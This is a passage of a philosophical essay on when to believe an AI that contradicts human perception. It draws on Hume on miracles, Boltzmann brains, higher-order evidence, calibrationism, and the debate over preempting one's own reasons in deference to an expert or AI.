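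Using systems with different designs helps against faults in the designs, but not if the systems learned from the same misleading data or the same programmer misunderstood the problem while writing each of them. The listener also has only the AI's word that the hundred sources exist and agree with it, so a single fault or lie could account for all of them. They count as separate evidence only when somebody else checks them.

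Hume accepted that independent witnesses can justify belief in a very surprising event. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, he thought philosophers ought to believe it. But a royal court could agree on a false story far more easily than those authors could. If the royal physicians and the whole court swore that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, Hume would believe that they were lying or had been fooled.

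Earman takes a similar view of people who say aliens abducted them. He wouldn't believe them even if a worldwide poll found hundreds of millions of such people, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. He attributes the similarity of the aliens they draw to television and the press. He adds that even if someone kept the witnesses apart, they would still have to rule out that humans are "hard wired" to have such experiences.

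This possibility also weakens the case against the AI. Billions of people would testify that humans don't have tails, but they would say the same thing if all humans had a blind spot about tails, so the agreement of another billion people would not help rule out the blind spot.

### The dispute over Hume's argument

Earman has several objections to Hume's argument. He reads Hume as treating long, unbroken experience as complete proof of a law of nature, so that no report of an exception could be believed. Hume discusses an Indian prince who had never known cold weather and refused to believe in ice. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. Earman replies that if unbroken experience gave certainty, no testimony could have changed the prince's mind, and science could not progress either.

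Earman also thinks Hume's maxim is empty. He prefers to read it as saying only that testimony makes a miracle credible when it makes the miracle more likely than not, which nobody would deny. On that reading, following Hume's further instruction to subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger means counting the same evidence twice. Earman challenged Hume's admirers to find a claim in the essay that is both interesting and plausible.

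Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, called Earman's critique of Hume an "abusive and merciless attack", and in *Hume, miracles, and probabilities* he responded to it with another reading of Hume's maxim. Stephen Nygaard tested two ways of expressing the maxim in terms of probability and found one valid but useless and the other invalid. William Vanderburgh defended Hume differently in 2005, according to a summary in the Debunking Christianity blog post *In Defense of David Hume* (2018). He argued that if the evidence for laws of nature is the best that people ever have, the evidence for a miracle can at most equal it, and the right response would be to suspend judgement. On that view, Yudkowsky's AI could at most lead its listener to suspend judgement. But this assumes that no testimony could be better than the evidence for a law, and Earman's calculations about independent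 witnesses are a reason to doubt that.

In his later paper, Millican accepts that the maxim is wrong as it stands. Hume assumed that a given kind of testimony has a fixed strength, whatever it reports, and Price assumed the same while arguing against him. Hume also overlooked how many ways a report can be false. In a draw with four possible outcomes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the maxim sets a standard about three times too strict. In a large lottery, the standard is too strict by a much larger factor. Millican still credits Hume with what he considers the most important insight in the argument, that the prior matters.

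Millican's repaired maxim says that testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that very event would be less probable than the event itself. In terms of the model, *m* × *k* must be smaller than the prior. He points out that this version can't dismiss miracles wholesale, because somebody has to find out how often people falsely report that kind of event. Earman likewise expects religious enthusiasts to be poor witnesses to miracles, but says that only research into collective hysteria and particular cases could show it. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to set a limit on what to believe from an AI needs to study the false things that faulty AIs actually say.

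Hume seems to have softened his position. In editions before 1768 he wrote that testimony for a miracle could never make it even probable, and he then changed this to say that it never had. The weaker claim fits the case of an AI better, since it leaves open the possibility that a better witness might make a miracle probable.

### How likely is it that you are deluded?

The model needs a prior, and it is hard to find one for the claim that all humans have tails and can't notice them. Doctors can estimate how common a genetic condition is by counting cases, but nobody can count defects that everyone has and nobody can notice. We have discovered none so far, but we would have discovered none even if there were dozens.

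Looking behind you doesn't help either. You will see no tails whether there are none or a blind spot hides them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and looking doesn't change your odds. Millican notices a similar difficulty with Hume's case against the resurrection of Jesus. Christians agree that dead people stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, but believe God made an exception. More examples of people staying dead don't settle whether he did.

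A claim doesn't become more likely because ordinary observation can't refute it. Anyone could refute the plain claim that humans have tails by looking. The AI's version can't be refuted this way only because it adds a blind spot that hides the tails, and the two together can't be more probable than the blind spot alone. Looking no longer counts against the claim, but the need for a blind spot lowers its prior probability.

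A listener who gave tails a prior of zero could never learn of them from any evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Yudkowsky's refusal to believe that 2 + 2 = 3 comes close to assigning such a prior. Earman thinks the prince should have given ice some small chance, because he must have seen steam turn to water and molten metal harden. The AI's listener knows about stroke patients and the gap in the visual field of every eye. These are reasons to give a shared blind spot some chance, but they don't determine how much. Earman says one can find an analogy for almost anything, even resurrection, for which near-death experiences would serve.

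An upper limit on the prior is easier to set. Yudkowsky's readers suggested many delusions that all humans might have. If you gave each of 500 such suggestions one chance in 100, you would expect about five to be true. If at most one could be true, and you thought there was one chance in ten that any was, their average prior would be only one in 5,000, though individual priors would vary widely.

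The listener may not need an exact prior. If *m* and *k* are both one in 1,000, a claim becomes more likely than not when its prior is above one in a million, so the listener only has to judge whether the prior is above that threshold. The prior for hidden contradictions in the mathematics of infinity could well be above it. The prior for tails seems far below it, because that claim would require a much broader blind spot. But the listener has to make this judgement with the same mind that the AI has just said is defective.

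## If your own mind may be at fault, can you rely on your audit of the AI?

Yudkowsky's listener trusts the AI because a human inspected it and scored its past answers. If a brain defect can hide a tail, one can also hide faults in software. One of Yudkowsky's readers concluded that he would never have a reason to believe he had the blind spot the AI described rather than one that kept him from seeing how bad the AI was.

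The objection is that your evidence that people have no tails and your evidence that the AI is sound both reached you through the same brain. If you have a reason to distrust what you see when you look at people's backs, you seem to have an equal reason to distrust what you saw in the code.

### Tails and the stock market

Several readers debated this question using the example of an AI that reports that all humans have tails. The doubter who began the exchange considered two explanations. The report might be true, or the AI might be a chatbot that shuffles English sentences, whose builder got the 99% success rate by feeding it the answers along with the questions. Someone who had spent years on the project would have a strong motive not to notice this, and the doubter thought such self-deception was much more likely than that all humans have tails.

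Another reader answered that a careful builder would have tested the AI with questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. The doubter agreed that the builder might believe such tests had taken place, but thought the builder was more likely to be wrong about that than about people not having tails, however thorough the tests were. When Yudkowsky objected that the builder had seen the AI's code and performance, the doubter replied that the builder had also seen that people don't have tails. If one of these observations was a hallucination, the doubter thought it was more likely to be the one about the AI.

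A third reader thought "however thorough" was too strong. Suppose the AI trades shares for months using information it collects online, and its fund keeps growing while you read webcomics. To insist that the AI has no intelligence, you would have to believe you had been beating the market yourself without knowing it. This reader concluded that deceiving yourself about some tests would be as unlikely as anything the AI might say about humanity.

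Five years later somebody pointed out a gap in this reply. The profits rule out an AI with no intelligence at all, but not one that is reliable about markets and talks nonsense about tails. A builder who had "proved" from the code that the AI reasons perfectly might have missed an error that doesn't affect its trading. The reader who had thought of the stock-market example found nothing to disagree with.

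The doubter was right about tests that only the builder remembers. Trading profits are harder to dismiss as delusions, because a bank, a broker and a tax office also keep records of them. To imagine all those records, the builder would need a defect nearly as broad as the one that hides tails. But the later reply still applies if the builder inspected the code competently and remembers the inspection accurately, because a fault can get through anyway, as faults in ordinary software often do.

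This makes the objection stronger against some claims than others. An audit can fail for ordinary reasons, but your eyes could be wrong about tails only for extraordinary ones, so the audit is more likely to be at fault. In Yudkowsky's example of hidden contradictions in the mathematics of infinity, both failures would be fairly ordinary, since Frege overlooked a contradiction for years and programmers overlook bugs. Neither failure is then clearly more likely, and a good enough audit could settle the question.

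So the reader who said he would *never* have a reason to prefer the AI's explanation was wrong. His alternative is also less natural than it looks, because it is hard to see why every human brain would have a special blindness to faults in AI, which nobody had built until recently. Carelessness and wishful thinking explain a missed fault much better.

### Three ways to be wrong

The symmetry objection treats "my mind may be at fault" as a single worry, but at least three explanations of the AI's report are worth separating:

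- **A narrow blind spot.** All humans fail to notice one fact, as the AI claims, and otherwise perceive and reason normally.
- **A missed fault.** Your mind works as well as anyone's, the AI's claim is false, and the audit overlooked whatever makes the AI assert it.
- **A general breakdown.** Your perception, memory and reasoning have all failed, as in a dream or a delirium.

A narrow blind spot leaves the audit usable, because a person who can't notice tails can still read code and count right answers. But a blind spot that hid tails would have to be much broader, and it could affect any part of the audit that involved human bodies. If the AI had mentioned tails during testing, you would have marked the answer wrong, so one of its two known errors might have been a correct answer about tails.

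Your audit is still some evidence even if it may have missed a fault. The more often competent inspectors overlook faults of this kind, the less weight it deserves. You can estimate that rate from other people's mistakes in inspecting other software, so the estimate doesn't depend on what you saw in this code.

If your mind has broken down generally, you have nothing left to rely on. You may never have read the AI's code, and perhaps no AI has told you anything. One reader suggested that the AI might say you can't program, don't own a computer and are talking to a bowl of cereal. Somebody asked why you would believe anything a bowl of cereal said. Another reader made the same point seriously about an item on someone else's list, saying that if the item were true, your memories of examining the AI would be no evidence that it was reliable.

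In some cases, a human defect both causes the AI's fault and conceals it. In one reader's dialogue, the AI asks its programmer why he put a denial mechanism into its program. He replies that he didn't know he had, and that perhaps his own denial mechanism kept him from seeing it. But an AI that had inherited its maker's inability to see tails would not report them, so a report of tails is evidence that the AI doesn't have that particular defect.

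### Evidence that discredits itself

The problem of a general breakdown also arises in cosmology. According to some theories that cosmologists take seriously, the universe is so vast and long-lasting that particles moving at random will occasionally form a conscious brain with false memories. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. In such a universe, these brains would greatly outnumber ordinary people with the same experiences, so it seems that you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

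The physicist Sean Carroll replies that accepting this conclusion undermines the reasons for believing it. People believe in a vast universe because of astronomical observations and the laws of physics. A Boltzmann brain's memories of these things are random, so they aren't evidence about the universe. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable and recommends rejecting it even though no observation counts against it.

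Someone who inferred a general breakdown from the AI's report would be in the same position. The report deserves belief because of the audit, and a person whose mind has failed altogether has no reason to think there was an audit. This doesn't prove that your mind is sound, since a dream can include the feeling of having checked. One reader dreamed that anyone could fly by sticking out their elbows and flapping, woke up thrilled at the discovery, and still believed it for a fraction of a second.

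Carroll's remedy has critics. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), the physicist Don Page finds it a bit disturbing to need a separate principle of cognitive instability when Bayes' rule ought to be enough. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that the instability is an illusion. His main example does not involve cosmology.

You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. You then read the label, which says the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you can trust what you read, so you should believe that you have taken it. If you have taken it, you can't trust what you read on the label, which seems to be your only reason for thinking you took it.

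Elga avoids the circularity by asking how likely you were, before you looked, to see those words under each explanation. Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could disturb your vision. You would then see those words only if you had taken the drug, so you should conclude that you have. This conclusion relies on what you already knew about what could make you see those words, not on your being able to read labels now. What you see can be evidence both that your eyes are unreliable and that they happen to be right this time.

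Now suppose you had given a small chance to many odd explanations, such as other drugs, failing eyes or a mix-up at the factory. To illustrate Elga's point with numbers, say there are 50, including Labelscramble, each with a prior of one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of producing this sight. Say the chance of the sight is one in a billion if nothing odd is going on. After reading the label, you should think it about 5,000 times more likely that something odd is going on than that nothing is. But Labelscramble gets a probability of only 2%, because all 50 explanations are equally likely.

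In another version, Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while a factory mix-up always puts the name of a real drug on the bottle. A readable label is then almost decisive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, but it is still strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

The AI's listener can reason the same way. A report of tails is good evidence that something is wrong, but the cause could be a blind spot, a fault in the AI, a colleague's hoax or a dream. If *m* and *k* are both one in 1,000, as before, and the blind spot has a prior of one in a billion, then after the report a missed fault is about 1,000 times more likely than the blind spot. If an unnoticed dream or delirium has a prior of one in 10,000, and a one in ten million chance of containing this claim, it is about 100 times less likely than the blind spot.

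The figure for a general breakdown is low because of a point Elga takes from Page and others. A randomly formed brain could have an enormous range of experiences, most of them unlike a human life, so an orderly life is much better evidence of being an ordinary human than of being such a brain. A disordered mind is likewise unlikely to produce months of consistent memories of code reviews and bank statements. Elga also mentions an episode of insanity with the illusion of coherence, and a conspiracy in which everyone you have met is an actor. Orderly memories do little to rule out either, but neither would be a reason to believe in tails.

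### The pilot short of oxygen

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well you are reasoning, while first-order evidence is about the question you are reasoning about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces the idea with a pilot named Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence strongly supports this conclusion. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get this kind of calculation right only half the time.

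The pilot's altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, yet it seems reckless for her to carry on over the Pacific as if nothing had changed. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye pairs her with a student who has solved a logic puzzle and then hears from a classmate that somebody drugged his coffee. The drug undetectably reduces people's chance of solving the puzzle to 50%. The student is more like Yudkowsky's listener than the pilot is, because he has only someone else's word that his mind isn't working.

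Aisha cannot show that she is immune to hypoxia by arguing that her evidence supports her conclusion that she has enough fuel. That argument assumes her calculation is correct, which is what is in doubt. David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), defends a principle called Independence that excludes a similar move in disagreements. When you judge how far to trust somebody's opinion on a question, you may not rely on the reasoning that led to your own opinion on it.

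Under Independence, the listener can't argue, "I see no tail, so I can't have a blind spot about tails," but the builder can't argue, "I found no fault in the code, so I can't be blind to its faults," either. If you had to set aside every belief you couldn't support independently, you would soon have to doubt almost everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova avoid this by requiring you to revise a belief only as far as you have good independent reason to think it mistaken.

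Inspectors are known to miss faults, so you have a reason to doubt the audit that doesn't depend on what the AI says. Your reason to doubt your eyes about tails, however, comes almost entirely from the AI's claim, which is only as reliable as the AI.

Aisha's position is also easier because reading a dial is much simpler than calculating fuel. She can still trust her reading of the altimeter, even though the brain she reads it with may be short of oxygen. The AI's listener must use a hard judgement, that a complex program is sound, to overturn an easy one, that people have no tails. A defect could spoil the easy judgement and spare the hard one, as anosognosia can, but that would be unexpected. Claims about infinity are closer to Aisha's case, since the mathematics may be as hard as the audit. Some of the AI's record, such as the balance of its trading fund, is also as easy to read as a dial.

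The listener is better off than Aisha in another respect. Hypoxia could spoil any calculation she makes, and Joshua DiPaolo argues that higher-order evidence typically casts doubt on beliefs in this way, whatever they are about. He contrasts it with learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall, which undermines your belief that the wall is red but would not undermine a belief that it isn't. A narrow blind spot is like the lamp, because it gives you reason to distrust your failure to see tails but no reason to distrust a page of code.

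### How much confidence to give up

Calibrationists hold that your confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable you would expect to be in the circumstances. In Roger White's version, your credence in a conclusion you draw from your evidence should equal your prior expected reliability on the matter. On this view, Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel should fall to 0.5, however convincing her sums look to her.

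Suppose that, after weighing the explanations, you give the AI a 30% chance of being right about the tails and the blind spot, and would otherwise be practically certain to be right yourself. Your expected reliability about tails is then 70%, so you should be 70% confident that people don't have them, however plainly you seem to see their backs. You have to get the 30% by comparing the blind spot with a missed fault and the other explanations, because White's rule doesn't supply it.

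White's rule also ignores what the first-order evidence supports. Suppose another pilot has the same gauge readings as Aisha but miscalculates and concludes that the fuel will run out. If pilots in those conditions are right 75% of the time, the rule gives this pilot a credence of 0.75 in the wrong answer. To avoid this, Sliwa and Horowitz propose a principle called Evidential Calibration in *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015). Under this principle, the evidence determines which answer to favour, and expected reliability determines how strongly. Both pilots should then have a credence of 0.75 that there is enough fuel, though the one who miscalculated will find this hard to recognise.

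Miriam Schoenfield defends calibrationism by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 and is always late does better to plan on leaving at 10. Similarly, believing exactly what the evidence supports would be the best plan if people followed it perfectly, but people who expect to make mistakes may do better by planning to lower their confidence when warned. Sophie Horowitz objects that this reasoning would also recommend planning to eat a sandwich before thinking, which hardly seems a rule of rational belief. For someone listening to an AI, planning to heed every warning would be a poor plan, since it would include warnings from faulty machines.

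Other philosophers reply that Aisha should go on believing what her first-order evidence supports. Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies think she should also go on believing that her evidence supports it. On Smithies's view, an ideally rational person is never mistaken about what the evidence supports, though he accepts that ordinary people can't reach this standard. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio instead thinks Aisha should believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't show it.

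These views have an advantage, because calibrationists ask Aisha to set aside good evidence she still has. A perfect reasoner who did this would usually become less accurate. But holding on to the belief looks dogmatic, especially if she has passengers. Separating the levels also has strange results. As Horowitz points out, after many such flights Aisha could count every conclusion she still believed as a success and infer that altitude never affects her. A builder who scored an AI only against his own opinions would learn just as little about the AI's reliability.

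Calibrationism may also undermine itself. If enough good philosophers reject the principle that warnings should lower your confidence, the principle seems to require its followers to lose confidence in it. Elga proposes exempting such principles from their own demands, while Christensen thinks people should follow the right principle even when they have reason to doubt it. An AI could raise the same problem by telling its builder that audits never show an AI to be trustworthy.

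The reply that you should stick to the first-order evidence gives the listener less reason to disregard the AI than it gives the pilot to disregard her altitude. The altimeter reading is not evidence about fuel, but the AI's statement that humans have tails is evidence about tails as well as a warning about human brains. Even someone who ignored every warning about their own reasoning would have to weigh that statement against what they see.

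### Sums that can't be right

Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill and each work out a share in their head. They have equally good records at this, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become much less confident. In a more extreme version from 2007, the friend's figure for one share is larger than the whole bill. Jennifer Lackey imagines a friend who insists that 2 + 2 = 5. In such cases, most people think you may keep your opinion and conclude that your friend is wrong.

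Lackey takes such cases to show that Independence is false, because your only reason for doubting your friend seems to be your own answer. That isn't quite true of the oversized share, because anyone can see, without doing the disputed division, that a share can't exceed the total. Christensen offers a more general defence of Independence, using a case in which both friends seem to have checked their figures repeatedly with pencil and calculator and still get $43 and $45.

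Two people who have really checked that carefully almost never disagree, so something strange must have happened. One of you may be joking, lying for an experiment, drunk or hallucinating. You know you aren't joking, and you remember no drugs or dizzy spells, but you can't be so sure about your friend. Lackey calls this extra knowledge about yourself *personal information*. It favours your answer without relying on your sum, and you could have worked out the argument before you saw the bill.

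Some invented figures show why careful checking matters. Suppose you and your friend each make a mental slip one time in 20, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that your friend is joking or otherwise insincere. The odds that your friend rather than you is wrong are then about 51 to 50. Careful checking might reduce the chance of a slip to one in 100,000 each. Your friend's insincerity would then be a far more likely explanation for the disagreement than a slip by either of you, and the odds would rise to about 100 to 1 in your favour.

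The claim that people have tails looks like a case of this kind. You have seen, touched and X-rayed enough people to rule out an everyday slip, while the AI's claim may come from a bug. But the audit, taken at face value, removes the advantage that Christensen relies on, because you know that the AI is sincere and working properly, and you know much less about yourself. Christensen remarks that most disorders of reasoning have noticeable signs, but a shared blind spot would have none. If Yudkowsky's stipulations were certain, you could no longer dismiss the AI as you would a friend who was probably joking.

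They aren't all certain, though, because Yudkowsky hedged some of them. You may still dismiss a claim that is as improbable as tails, and a better audit would leave fewer claims you could dismiss this way.

No audit, however good, could justify believing the AI over yourself about simple arithmetic, because you need arithmetic to judge the AI's record. You have to count a couple of hundred claims and subtract two mistakes. If you came to believe that 2 + 2 = 3, you could no longer trust that count, and so would lose your reason for believing the AI. Yudkowsky could let the AI overrule him about infinity without this problem, because counting its mistakes doesn't require infinite sets.

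## Should a better judge's verdict replace your reasons or be weighed with them?

Suppose you have audited the AI and accept that it is a better judge of some subject than you are. You probably already had reasons for your own opinions on it. Philosophers disagree about what to do with those reasons once the AI gives its verdict. On the *preemption view*, the verdict replaces them. On the *total evidence view*, you weigh the verdict together with them, though it may count for much more than they do.

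The philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapted preemption from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and Arnon Keren, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have defended versions of it. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the law requires it. The driver knows about other considerations, such as being in a hurry or the cost of a ticket, but doesn't weigh them in deciding. Likewise, people who believe an authority preemptively remember their own reasons but don't base the belief on them.

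### The argument from track records

Raz considers someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does, and who responds by giving its opinion extra weight. The person first makes up his own mind, then adds weight to the authority's side if it disagrees. When the extra weight changes his answer, his error rate falls to the authority's, but it stays at its old, higher level when he keeps his own answer. Raz concludes that the person can match the authority's record only by adopting its verdict every time.

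Say an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are independent of the AI's. You will disagree on 32% of the questions. If you always take the AI's answer, you will be right 95% of the time. If you stick to your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, you will be right only 82.5% of the time.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time. People who occasionally overrule a better judge make a similar mistake.

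But Raz assumes that you have no other relevant information. You might be able to tell when your own judgement is especially good. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, and you can recognise a tenth of the questions on which you are right 99% of the time. If you overrule it on those and follow it on the rest, you will be right 95.4% of the time, slightly more often than if you always followed it. But if you overestimate yourself and are right on only 80% of those questions, the same policy will lower your accuracy to 93.5%.

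Lackey later suggested such a policy, according to Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, saying it might be more rational to defer except when you know, or are sure, that the authority is wrong. Hexsel repeats Grundmann's reply that laypeople are often certain of false things, and adds that their certainty often comes from not knowing the subject. So whether the policy would help you depends on how often you are right when you feel sure, which you could find out by keeping a record.

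### Weighing opinions correctly

Raz's argument works against people who give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies. Bayes' rule gives the right weight. The AI is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, and you are right 7 times for every 3 times you are wrong. When you disagree, the odds on the AI's answer are 19 divided by 7/3, or 57 to 7, so the AI is right 89% of the time. When you agree, you multiply the odds instead, and the shared answer is right 98% of the time.

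Someone who weighs opinions this way will never overrule the AI on these questions, so they will give the same answers as someone who preempts and differ only in confidence. The person who preempts is 95% sure of every answer, while the person who weighs is 89% sure of about a third of them and 98% sure of the rest. Both are well calibrated, but the person who weighs has a better idea of which answers to check. Weighing is also slightly more accurate on one common measure, the average squared difference between credence and truth, where 0 is perfect. It scores 0.046, and preempting scores 0.048.

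Enough independent people can outweigh the AI. If three people, each right 70% of the time, all disagree with it, the AI still has a 60% chance of being right. If a fourth joins them, its chance falls to 39%. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines an expert on mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and faces 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. Grundmann accepts that the laypeople outweigh the expert if they work independently and all agree against the expert. If each is right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough.

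These figures assume that your errors and the AI's are independent. Suppose instead that, besides many mistakes of your own, you make every mistake the AI makes, perhaps because you both learned from the same flawed textbook. The AI is then right whenever you disagree. When you agree, it is right only 93% of the time, which is below its overall accuracy, because all its mistakes are on questions where you agree.

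### Reasons the authority has already used

Constantin and Grundmann have another argument for preemption, which applies even to people who weigh opinions carefully. Grundmann imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein rejected the ordinary idea that two events either are simultaneous or are not. Her everyday experience supports that idea, but Einstein knew about such experience and was better at judging what it shows. If Sara weighs her experience against his verdict, she counts it twice, and her credence moves away from his, which she has reason to think is more rational.

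Grundmann limits the argument to cases where Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that he relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer.

Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely beforehand. A satellite image that is right nine times in ten points to rain, and your barometer, which is right three times in four, points to dry weather. An AI that has seen both starts with the image's odds of 9 to 1 for rain and divides them by 3 to account for the barometer. That leaves odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of rain. If you then adjust the AI's forecast for the barometer, you divide by 3 again, count the same evidence twice, and wrongly conclude that the chance of rain is 50%.

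Now suppose the AI predicts rain without giving a probability. It does this whenever the satellite image points to rain, and it is right 90% of the time. If your barometer also points to rain, the chance of rain is 96%, but if it points to dry weather, the chance is 75%. You should use the barometer even though the AI has already used it, because the reading helps you work out how strong the AI's evidence was.

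This example helps assess an objection from Katherine Dormandy, described in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022). She argues that an authority's belief and a good reason of your own can together support a claim better than the authority's belief does alone. She is right if the authority hasn't used your reason or gives only a bare verdict, but not if it gives a well-calibrated probability that already takes your reason into account.

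Jäger similarly objects that if you stop basing a belief on good reasons, you are worse off than before. Grundmann replies that even when you agree with an expert, it is safer to rely on the expert, because you may have reached the right answer by luck. But if the expert turns out to be a fraud, you will need your own reasons again, so they are worth remembering.

Jäger's main objection is that authorities don't know everything. His example is the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed. Jäger suspects that the instructor had not considered the trainee's possibly good reasons. Grundmann's conditions allow for this, since a trainee with reason to think his instructor had missed something could still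 take it into account.

Jäger also thinks preemption neglects understanding. A good teacher usually wants pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong, not to drop it and copy the answer. Grundmann agrees that understanding is valuable but denies that you need it before you may believe an expert. Yudkowsky's listener, whom the AI may be unable to persuade, would have to believe the AI without that understanding.

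Keren defends preemption by arguing that trusting people means lowering your guard, and that you keep your guard up if you check what they tell you against your own reasons. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren explains what full trust involves without showing when it is rational. Someone deciding whether to believe an AI needs to know when full trust is rational.

### Deference in symbols

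Philosophers also state these views as rules about probability. Let C be your credence and A the AI's credence. You treat the AI as an *expert function* if, for every claim *p* and every number *x*:

C(*p* | A(*p*) = *x*) = *x*

The upright bar means "given that". In words, if you learned that the AI's credence in *p* was *x*, yours would become *x* too. When you also have private evidence *e*, there are two ways to extend the rule:

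- C(*p* | A(*p*) = *x* and *e*) = *x*. You adopt the AI's credence and your evidence makes no difference. This is preemption, and it is correct when the AI has already taken *e* into account.
- C(*p* | A(*p* | *e*) = *x* and *e*) = *x*. You adopt the credence the AI would have if it learned *e* as well. Elga calls a source that you treat in this way a guru.

If the AI already knows *e*, both rules give the same answer. If it doesn't, only the second makes use of what you know.

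An expert function must be certain what its own credences are. If you learn all the AI's credences, you become certain of what they are, and the rule says that your credences should match the AI's on this matter too. The rule therefore can't apply to an AI that is unsure of its own opinions. Kevin Dorst and his co-authors proposed a weaker condition called *total trust*, which can. It says that for every quantity X and every number *t*:

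E<sub>C</sub>(X | E<sub>A</sub>(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here E<sub>C</sub> is your estimate and E<sub>A</sub> is the AI's. For example, if you learn that the AI expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, you should expect at least 10 millimetres too. Dorst and his co-authors show that you totally trust a source exactly when you would rather use its opinions than your own for every decision.

Even total trust is too strong if you have independent evidence. Suppose you are right 70% of the time and think the answer to a question is yes, while the AI is 95% sure it is no. By the earlier arithmetic, you should be 89% sure it is no, but total trust requires at least 95%. You would still accept the AI's answer, but you should refuse to risk £12 to win £1 on it, because that bet is worth taking only if the answer is more than 92% likely to be right. The simplest remedy is to tell the AI what you know and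 ask it again.

### Absurd and wicked verdicts

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject testimony that is plainly false or outrageous. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her own evidence, she has to believe him. Someone raised among white supremacists may also sincerely judge that she should follow their leaders, because their teaching has shaped her judgement. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers instead, and in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) she concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively.

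Jäger replies that leaders of this kind are not authorities, if an authority must really be better placed to find the truth. He admits that this reply doesn't help followers who can't tell whether their leader is an authority. It also wouldn't help the builder of an AI that only seemed reliable.

Grundmann argues that an expert's verdict replaces only those of your reasons that belong to the expert's own subject. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you can't reject the advice because of your own medical opinions, but you can reason that you would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. He thinks reasons from outside the subject are enough to reject most of the outrageous verdicts he considers. But he accepts that in a community cut off from other doctors and moral teachers, the patient should believe the doctor about the pills,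 and a churchgoer should believe a pastor's outrageous moral verdict. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject his view.

Grundmann accepts these results partly because true claims can sound absurd. If you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator, it could stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect almost no gap. He compares preempted reasons to the look of objects under a red lamp. Once a trustworthy colleague has told you about the lamp, you can't show the colleague is wrong by looking again and seeing more red.

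But what you see loses all its weight only if you fully trust the colleague's word. Grundmann allows that when you have only weak evidence of someone's expertise, their verdict may only partly discredit your reasons, and you may then reject it just because it is absurd. Your evidence that an AI is sound will rarely be complete, so this exception will often apply. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) takes the middle position that whether you should treat experts as authorities or as advisers depends on the circumstances.

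In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey discusses experts who abuse people's trust. Hexsel describes one of her cases, a gynaecologist who assaulted patients, and supposes that such a doctor tells a patient the procedure is standard. Under preemption, she seems obliged to believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and that a patient who is already being abused has good reason to think the doctor is lying. Preemption could therefore at most require you to adopt an AI's judgement, and you would need separate evidence of its honesty before believing what it says.

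### Lange's rule for AI

Few philosophers have applied this debate to machines. Lange names Wolkenstein and Hauswald among the exceptions, and Jäger lists Hauswald among those who think preemption is never the right response to a human authority. Lange considers what he calls AI Preemptionism, the view that an AI authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. The view is attractive because some systems are very accurate, don't get tired and lack some human biases. But he thinks three of the objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

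The first is that authorities can miss things. Because an AI is so often right, and its reasoning is hard to follow, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The second is that people can become trapped in a bad community of belief. AI systems can shape what people read and see without their noticing, and Lange says such systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. The third is that preemption cuts people off from their own reasons. A doctor who defers to an opaque diagnosis gives up her own medical reasons without getting new ones.

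The first two are mainly warnings about trusting an AI that doesn't deserve it, and a preemptionist could accept them. The remark about hesitation applies better to a scanner that gives only a diagnosis than to a chatbot, which can express doubts and offer reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced its answer. Yudkowsky's AI states how sure it is, so its builder would have some warning when it was unsure.

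Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to your reasons without replacing them. In practice, he says, you should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
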